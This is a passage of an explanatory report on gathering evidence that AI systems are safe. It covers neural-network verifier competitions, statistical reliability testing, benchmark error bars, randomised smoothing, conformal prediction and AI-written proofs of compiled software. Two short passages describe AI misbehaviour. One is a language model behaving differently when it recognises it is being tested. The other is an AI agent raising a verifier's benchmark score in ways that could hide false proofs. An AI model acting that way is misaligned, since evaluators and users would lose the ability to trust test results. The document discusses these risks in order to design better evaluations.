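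SobolBox samples inputs, estimates the range of the outputs, and answers "proved" if that range contains no violation, without attempting a proof. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition accepted 204 of them as correct, and SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks. Most of these answers were probably right, but the competition gives a correct guess the same score as a proof.

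A stronger safeguard is to make each tool produce evidence that a simpler program can check. A counterexample already works this way. For a proof, the evidence can be the list of cases the verifier split the problem into, with a short calculation for each. In the small network from the hand calculation, one case has *y* = 2*x*₁ with *x*₁ at most 1. If *y* could reach 2.5, then 2*x*₁ ≥ 2.5. Doubling the limit on *x*₁ gives 2*x*₁ ≤ 2, a contradiction. The certificate for this case only needs to list which inequalities to combine and the multiplier for each. A checker confirms that the cases cover every input and uses exact fractions to verify the arithmetic. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the cases or calculations.

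Marabou can produce such certificates. The first checkers for them were ordinary C++ programs that might contain bugs or rounding errors, so researchers wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove the checking procedure correct. Another approach is to prove the verifier's own code correct, as *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does for one component of a verifier called VeRAPAk. The VNN-COMP organisers want to require certificates eventually, but did not in 2026. Certificates from a large branch-and-bound search can be very long, and exact checking does not remove the differences between networks computed with real numbers and the rounded versions that people run.

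### A verifier written by an AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from a person's instructions, often without the person reading the code closely. Vibecheck combines most of the known methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they think may be new. It finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, which several universities have developed for years. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

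Vibecheck had no wrong answers, but the 1,161 counterexamples it found in the regular track are little evidence that its proofs are sound, because it has no reason to attempt a proof once it has found a counterexample. Cases where a counterexample exists but vibecheck missed it are more informative. The results contain at least 22 of these, counting those where α,β-CROWN found the counterexample, and vibecheck never claimed a proof in any of them. Even if these were a random sample, finding no false proofs in 22 cases would be compatible with a false-proof rate of up to about 13%. Vibecheck may also have claimed no proofs in these cases because it ran out of time before reaching a verdict.

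No tool refuted any of Vibecheck's 1,947 claimed proofs, and on many benchmarks α,β-CROWN proved the same number of properties. This makes gross unsoundness unlikely, but the two tools share methods and could share mistakes, including the assumption of exact arithmetic. An AI agent can also improve a verifier's score by repeatedly testing changes on old benchmarks, and that feedback would not expose a false proof that nobody has refuted. There is no sign that this happened. VNN-COMP lists Bak as one of its two general chairs, but the organisers have published the results and the evaluation software, so others can repeat the runs. Vibecheck's rank is good evidence that AI can write a fast and capable verifier, but relying on its proofs would still require certificates or a careful review of the code.

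### Do these proofs matter in use?

Even a correct proof of local robustness covers only tiny changes to one test image, while a car's camera has to deal with fog, stickers and unfamiliar angles. A new photograph will almost certainly fall outside every region that anyone has verified. Proofs about more realistic changes can also be narrow. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements, but some are only a hundredth of a millimetre.

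Researchers reply that robustness was merely the easiest property to state. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field treated programming-language support as secondary to algorithms. The first version of VNN-LIB could not relate a network's output to its input, or compare two runs of the same network. One team had to add connections that copied the inputs to the outputs, and another built the trigonometry of a power grid into its network. Each tool also had its own specification parser, and the parsers differed in the details they accepted.

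*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the language a formal grammar and strict types, and allows nonlinear formulas and several networks in one property. A team can now compare two runs to state monotonicity, for instance that a larger input never produces a smaller output. All the regular 2026 benchmarks had a version in the new language. In the extended track, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks. These counterexamples are faults only if the advisories should be monotonic, just as violations of the second of the ten original properties are faults only if that property should hold.

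Verifiers are also beginning to cover new kinds of properties and systems. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds support for fairness over continuous ranges of inputs, small errors in a network's weights, and networks that process video or graphs. When exact analysis is infeasible, the tool offers a probabilistic guarantee. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) addresses programs that combine learned components with ordinary code. A related contest, ARCH-COMP, tests networks that control a system. Sasaki and colleagues describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which checks single networks.

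Some of the new properties cover every state a controller can encounter. The Cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety certificate, a network that marks states as safe, is valid throughout a bounded set of states. The leading tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. But these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Nobody can specify all the possible states of a street in the same way.

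The image-generator benchmark is meant to cover a similarly broad range of inputs for pictures. One network draws a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the car ahead, and a second estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true value across a range of the five numbers. A proof therefore covers changes in distance and surroundings instead of pixel noise. It applies only to scenes that the generator can draw, so someone still has to test how closely these resemble real roads.

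## How strong a claim can a sample of tests support?

The shop cannot prove how the language model in its refund assistant will behave, because verifiers cannot handle networks that large, but it can run the assistant many times and count the failures. If the shop wants to claim that at most one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a short calculation gives the number of runs it needs.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

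If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The shop looks for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm on the left is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 failure-free runs.

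As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the limit. The 95% is not the probability that the claim is true.

A trial can allow one failure, but it then needs more runs. The chance of at most one failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which drops to 5% when *np* is about 4.74. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, the shop needs about 47,000 runs if it allows one failure and about 63,000 if it allows two. It has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If it plans 30,000 runs, sees one failure and only then extends the trial to 47,000, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

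A good assistant can also fail the trial. One that goes wrong once in 20,000 runs fails half as often as the shop allows, but has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for planning trials that limit the chances of both failing a good assistant and passing a bad one. To pass this assistant 95% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 runs only 5% of the time, the shop would need about 315,000 runs and would accept up to about 22 failures.

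### One failure in a billion hours

Critical systems in civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). By the same calculation, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single computer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the target is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure within 30 years.

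*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure of such a system would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Engineers also repair the faults that testing exposes, so Butler and Finelli asked whether one could extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed its faults one by one. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause rare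 ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can rule that out.

Another approach is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can work when the other fails. If each version failed in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But an input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the other. In experiments with such programs, the benefit was much smaller than independent failures would give.

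The number of decisions matters more than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They were concerned with flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second, but a refund assistant is closer to the once-a-month system. The shop can run thousands of copies at once, so 30,000 runs are practical if a program can check the results. If a person has to check each run for five minutes, the work takes 2,500 hours.

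### What earlier evidence can add

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an observer believes about the failure rate before the tests. The test results then update it. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to show how little the tests contribute when the target is very high. For an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

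*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and a 0.1% chance of running a million. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe the claim before testing begins.

The developer's record could justify believing that the next system will meet its target, but the record is usually too short. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* past projects, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system misses its target.

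Zhao and colleagues reply that engineers often do have relevant evidence. A self-driving car may contain a simple safety subsystem that can bring it to a stop, and engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods. The team's method, conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't ask for a complete prior. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate meets some engineering goal *ε*, and the method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. When the tests produce no failures, that prior puts the probability *θ* on the goal itself and the rest just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to claim. Confidence in the limit reaches 95% after about

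*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

miles, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

In their example, the limit is the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developers aim to be 100 times safer. The ordinary zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs only 69 million, and one with 10% needs 476 million. At 95% prior confidence, the formula requires zero miles, so the conclusion rests entirely on the prior. The main dispute is therefore over where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the share of similar subsystems, verified in similar ways, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini had already objected that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

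High prior confidence is reasonable for a monitor of a few lines backed by a proof, but much harder to defend for a neural network. Even a strong prior doesn't make the aviation target practical to test. With 90% prior confidence in a goal 100 times stricter, the formula still requires about 750 million hours. A conservative prior can also increase the amount of testing needed after failures. After 43 deaths, supporting a rate 20% below that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with the classical method, but 79 billion with conservative inference and 90% prior confidence.

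Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the surrounding system should be designed so that no single program has to be that reliable. UK guidelines for nuclear power assumed that critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate safety mechanisms to provide the rest of the required reliability. The shop can do the same by placing a monitor between the assistant and the payment system.

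### Tests that are not independent

These figures are valid only if the tests are independent, the tests come from the operational domain, and the system stays the same. For AI systems, each of these assumptions can easily be false.

The shop's 30,000 runs might consist of 300 customer requests, each repeated 100 times. If the assistant always does the same thing with the same request, this amounts to 300 tests, and the limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. Usually the runs are only partly alike. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

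1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared templates on a set of school mathematics problems generated by changing the names and numbers in each template. With a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.74 between results on problems from the same template, 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. The typical random error of a model's score rose from 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates to 9.2 with ten. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Many benchmarks have such groups of related problems, including *Humanity's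 First Exam*, which has families of four questions.

The effect is smaller when the groups are more mixed. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, *ρ* was only about 0.04. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones. If all 40 tasks come from one project, the data contain no information about how projects differ, but other systems' results on the same tasks can supply it. Qiu used ten randomly chosen submissions to correct the error bars for the other 119, and the corrected error bars contained the true score in about 95% of cases.

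*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses a related problem in long sequences of runs. It uses a separate, unknown probability for a failure that directly follows another, so the assessor doesn't have to assume that each run is independent of the one before it.

### Error bars for benchmarks

Most benchmark scores are well away from 100%, and the usual way to express their uncertainty is the standard error. For a share *s* of correct answers to *n* independent questions, it is

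√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly has an interval from 77.5% to 82.5%. With 100 questions, it runs from 72% to 88%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score and adjusting it for groups of questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted error was three times the simple one.

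The formula is unreliable for small samples. A model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right has a standard error of zero, as if its score were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, which is just as easy to compute, gives 84% to 100% for the same result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on right-or-wrong questions. With 15 questions, Wilson intervals contained the true score 96% of the time, compared with 69% for intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the observed answers.

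When two models answer the same questions, a tester should compare them question by question. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 1.26 points and one model leads by 3 points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the difference a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If the models tend to miss the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 2.5 points and the lead is statistically significant.

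The right error bar also depends on what the score is meant to measure. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running each question many times can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy almost exact, but it can't remove the uncertainty about questions outside the set. In a comparison of 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

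NIST also demonstrates mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They give narrower intervals but need more assumptions. They can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid, but their answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the arguments. On the table problems, the differences lay between questions. NIST announced a companion draft on planning, running and reporting evaluations in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

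These error bars don't include the effect of choices that stay the same throughout an evaluation, such as the prompt's wording or the model that marks the answers. If a different wording would move the score by 3 points, adding more questions only makes the score for one wording more precise.

### Tests that differ from use

Generalized accuracy covers questions like those in the benchmark, but users may ask different ones. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Neither tester made a mistake, but a German customer would see an accuracy of about 90.7%, because Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs.

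Wiesbrock proposes describing the operational domain as a probability model. An engineer first lists the things that can occur and their properties. For a driverless train, these include the weather, the curves of the track, the signals, and people or vehicles nearby. The engineer then states how often each property occurs and how the properties depend on each other, for example that fewer pedestrians are out in the rain. A program combines these statements into probabilities for whole situations and draws test cases according to those probabilities. The engineer should keep dividing the situations into classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class.

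The model also makes old tests usable. A tester can weight the results for cats by 4/7 and those for dogs by 3/7, which gives 90.7% on average whichever set of pictures the tester used. However, re-weighting can make the estimate less precise. The set of 1,000 pictures with only 100 cats gives an estimate about as precise as 470 representative pictures would. Re-weighting also cannot make up for a class that has no tests.

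Here too, an average can meet a requirement even when the system fails it for a subgroup. Wiesbrock describes a system that is required to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average roughly meets the requirement, but the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Testing each group separately would take about 300 million cases without a miss per group, so nearly all of them would have to come from a simulator. The claim would then also depend on how realistic the simulator is.

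Wiesbrock reports that in experiments, even rough probability models gave better results than choosing combinations of properties without considering how often they occur. The probabilities of rare situations are hard to estimate because there are few data, and safety often depends on these situations. People also change their behaviour, so testers need to compare the probabilities regularly with what the system encounters in service.

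A system may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions only while they lasted. A language model can behave differently in tests even if nobody designed it to, because invented customers and tidy databases are clues that it is being tested. Suppose the refund assistant recognises 90% of the shop's tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves with real customers, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no limit. More tests of the same kind don't help, but the shop can build tests from past customer requests and check a random sample of live conversations.

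### A system that keeps changing

Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. If applied literally, the rule would reset the count of supporting tests to zero with every update.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence for an old version still counts after an update. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million death-free miles that their method requires, and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more, and with 80% confidence about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has direct prior evidence that the car meets its goal, only a belief that the new version is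 no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven so many miles that chance can hardly explain their lower rate of injury crashes. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If human drivers had, say, three injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 810 over this distance and Waymo's cars about 146. Allowing for random variation in the 146, the true reduction would be between about 79% and 85%. The larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers used the same roads at the same times of day, and whether minor crashes were reported in the same way for both groups.

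The 270 million miles can support a strong claim about injuries, but they can't show by themselves that the cars also cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths over this distance. A record with no deaths would give an upper limit of 1.11, slightly above the human rate, and a single death would raise the limit to about 1.76. The miles also pool different software versions and places, so they are weaker evidence about the latest version in a new city. In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo said that nobody was harmed, so the incident would not change the injury figures.

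The strength of a claim also depends on how detailed the records are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show whether all four were missed dangers. They show that seemingly cautious ways of using such a log can lead to claims that are too optimistic. Even a detailed log may not show whether the monitor was right to brake, because braking changes what happens next, so assessors have to simulate what would have happened without it.

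### Randomised smoothing

Two methods use random samples to support guarantees that an ordinary test score cannot give. Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks that are too large for a verifier. The program adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* for each pixel value. If the classifier answers "stop" with probability *p* on noisy copies, and *p* is above one half, the most frequent answer stays "stop" for every picture within a distance of

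*σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity falls below with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and the classifier labels them "stop" in a region that contains 99% of the cloud. An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement, 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture. More of the cloud crosses this boundary as it moves, but "stop" keeps its majority until the cloud's centre reaches the boundary. For any other region that contains 99% of the original cloud, the attacker has to move the cloud at least as far to remove that majority.

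Nobody knows *p* exactly, but the zero-failure bound gives a lower limit. If 299 noisy copies all produce the answer "stop", *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The independence assumption is safe here because the program draws the noise itself. In practice, users choose a higher confidence, since at 95% up to one certificate in 20 could be false. Larger samples increase the radius only slowly. If 10,000 copies all agree, it rises from 1.16 to about 1.72.

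The distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 allows an attacker to change one value completely. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, it allows a change of only 0.003 in each, less than one step on the standard brightness scale. The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's answers. However, each decision requires many runs, and noise makes pictures harder to classify. The guarantee applies only to the majority answer, which may still be wrong, and not to the original classifier.

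### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction deals with wrong answers by letting the system give more than one. The clinic could use it to decide which messages a nurse should read. It takes 999 messages with known labels that played no part in training, and computes a score for each, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly. To allow an error of 10%, the clinic sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as its threshold. In general, with *n* cases and an allowed error *α*, the rule is to take the score at position

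(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*),

rounded up. For a new message, the system returns every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, a label needs a probability of at least 0.2. When the model gives 0.95 to "urgent" and 0.05 to "routine", the system returns only "urgent". When it gives 0.7 and 0.3, the system returns both, and a nurse reads the message. However poor the model is, the labels returned include the correct one at least 90% of the time, because the new message's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the other 999, and so is at least 90% likely to be among the lowest 900. With a poor model, though, many messages get both labels.

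The guarantee is an average over all messages and over possible sets of 999. With one particular set, the system will usually include the correct label for between 88% and 92% of messages. More seriously, the system can reach 90% overall while failing on most urgent messages. Since 5% of the clinic's messages are urgent, it could include the correct label for 94% of routine messages but only 14% of urgent ones. The clinic can prevent this by computing a separate threshold for each label, though collecting 999 urgent messages at 50 a day takes about 20 days. The guarantee also fails if new messages differ systematically from the old ones, for instance during an epidemic.

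### How the kinds of evidence complement each other

| Evidence | What it covers | What it assumes | How it fails | What can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | One input or one run | The test oracle is right | The system fails on an input that nobody tried | Random sampling from the operational domain gives a failure rate; a proof can cover all inputs near the tested one |
| Statistical estimate | The average failure rate in the operational domain, at a stated confidence | Independent, representative tests of an unchanged system | Tests come in groups, use shifts, the system changes or recognises tests; very low rates need too many runs | A proven monitor can block the worst rare failures; checks in service can reveal shifts |
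| Probabilistic certificate | With smoothing, every input within a distance of one input; with conformal prediction, the share of cases in which the returned set contains the right answer | Correctly drawn noise for smoothing; new cases like the old ones for conformal prediction | Smoothing can certify a wrong answer, or rarely give a false certificate; a conformal average can hide a weak subgroup | Labelled tests measure how often certified answers are right; separate estimates expose weak subgroups |
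| Proof | Every case that the specification names | A correct trusted base | The specification leaves out something that matters, or the network is too large | Tests in real conditions expose gaps in the specification; sampling shows how often real inputs fall within it |

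## Can AI prove that the ordinary software around a model is correct?

Most of the shop's refund assistant is ordinary code, which can be proved correct even though the language model can't. The obstacle used to be time, since a proof about a real program could take experts years. In autumn 2026, three projects used AI to write proofs about compiled programs within weeks.

### How a proof assistant works

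Take the monitor that checks the assistant's refunds. For each order it stores the amount *paid* and the total *refunded* so far, and it approves a new refund only if

*refunded* + *amount* ≤ *paid*.

The specification is that no sequence of requests can bring the total refunded on an order above the amount paid. Like the proof for insertion sort, this one uses an invariant. The total starts at zero. A refused request leaves it unchanged, and an approved one keeps it within the limit, because the monitor checks this before approving it.

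A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, specifications and proofs in a formal language. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two of the best known. The user usually writes a proof as short commands, such as "use induction on the list of requests", and the assistant expands them into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. If the proof omits a case, such as a refused request, the kernel rejects it.

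The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it can check proofs from an unreliable author. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof writing one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again.

### The old cost

The standard example of a large program proof is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, a rate of about two lines of C per person per working day.

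The proof was about the C code, but computers run the machine instructions a compiler makes from it, and a faulty compiler can turn correct code into a faulty program. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a realistic C compiler proved in Rocq, among the first major successes of large-scale verification. The other is to prove that the compiled program matches its source. The seL4 developers did this for RISC-V, a relatively simple family of processors, as *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) reports, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler.

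AI at first reduced the work of writing proofs without replacing the expert. When Anthropic's Claude Code was new, a researcher at the verification company Galois was surprised by how many complex proof steps it could complete alone, but it still needed him as a "project manager", according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, published the largest of the three projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. For each library, developers write one or more entry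 points for the tests, which are small programs that pass the fuzzer's input to the library.

Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. A fuzz test checks that the program behaves properly on one input. The theorem replaces that input with all inputs below a certain size:

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program, run on *x*, exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check a programmer put in the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable share. To state the theorem in Rocq, the researchers needed a model of the machine that defines how instructions change the processor's registers and memory and how Linux responds to the program.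 Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The whole effort took a few weeks.

An attempted proof can also expose a bug. Suppose a program reads a number *n* from a file and copies *n* bytes into a 64-byte buffer. To prove the copy safe, Claude has to show that *n* is at most 64 whenever the copy runs. If nothing earlier guarantees this, a file with *n* = 65 is a counterexample. A fuzzer finds the bug only if it happens to generate a file that reaches the copy with *n* above 64.

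Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Some were logical errors and others were security holes, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, which attackers can often exploit.

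The proofs are far too long for people to read, but only the proof checker's kernel has to check them. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, and about 180 million lines in total. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines.

The guarantee has several limits, most of which come from the machine model:

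- It covers 239 entry points, so a function that no fuzz test calls may still crash.
- The model describes a RISC-V processor, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors.
- Each program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory.
- All library code is built into the program in advance, whereas most installations load shared libraries when the program starts.
- Real hardware can misbehave in ways that the model leaves out.

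Anthropic could not prove some targets correct and is publishing their specifications, along with the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes. Where Claude first had to fix a bug, the proof covers only the repaired program, and users keep running the old version until they update.

"Exits normally" is also a weak requirement, since a compression library that returned garbage could satisfy it. Claude went further with the zlib code in the Linux kernel and proved that it follows RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format.

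### Signal's encryption and an x86 program

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced on 10 November 2026, dealt with a more demanding kind of property. Its agents used Lean to prove that the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal hold, down to the machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the proof at over three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million for the study.

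A sound encryption protocol can still fail because of a mistake in the code that implements it, so DeepMind worked on the compiled program. The proof covers a small test program built around Signal's code for conversations between two people, but not the rest of libsignal, Signal's code library.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove and that the agents needed four weeks. People had to review only about 1% of the code base. DeepMind also put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a checked proof that this version was unsafe. This is mutation testing applied to a specification. If the altered program had still satisfied the specification, the specification would have been too weak to exclude the bug. The result is encouraging, but two known bugs are a small sample.

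The third project addressed one of the gaps in Anthropic's work. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and published a proof for an x86 program on 30 October. Leip believes this is the first proof to cover a complete run of a program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). It covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output.

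Much of the difficulty lies in code that the programmer never sees. Before a program's own code begins, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the simpler C library in Anthropic's project, does on RISC-V. The musl routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions. The glibc version that Zellic had to analyse has 316, with 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for particular processors.

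The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but limits what the program may write before that happens. It also assumes a particular processor, a single thread, no outside interference and a Linux kernel that grants every request for memory. The processor matters because glibc picks its routines to suit it, so on a computer with a different processor, the same file may run instructions that the proof does not cover.

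### What this makes provable in an AI system

These results cover libraries and test programs, but AI products contain the same kinds of code. A program that loads a model's weights has to read a large file, much as libexpat does, and a server that receives customers' messages needs encryption. The table gives examples of statements developers could try to prove.

| Part of the product | A provable statement | What it leaves open |
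|---|---|---|
| Loader for the model's weights | No file can crash it or make it write outside its own memory | Whether the weights are any good |
| Compiler | The compiled program behaves as its source code specifies | Whether the source code is right |
| Encryption | An eavesdropper on the connection cannot read the messages | Whether the shop's staff misuse them |
| Matrix multiplication | The result is within a stated distance of the exact one | Whether the model's answer is right |
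| Refund monitor | No order gets back more than the customer paid | Whether the customer deserved a refund |

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's computation. It consists of many sums of the form *a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ, and a computer rounds at every step, so a specification that demanded the exact result would be false. A usable one limits the error. In 32-bit arithmetic, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format, the error is at most about

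*n* × 2⁻²⁴ × (|*a*₁*b*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ*b*ₙ|).

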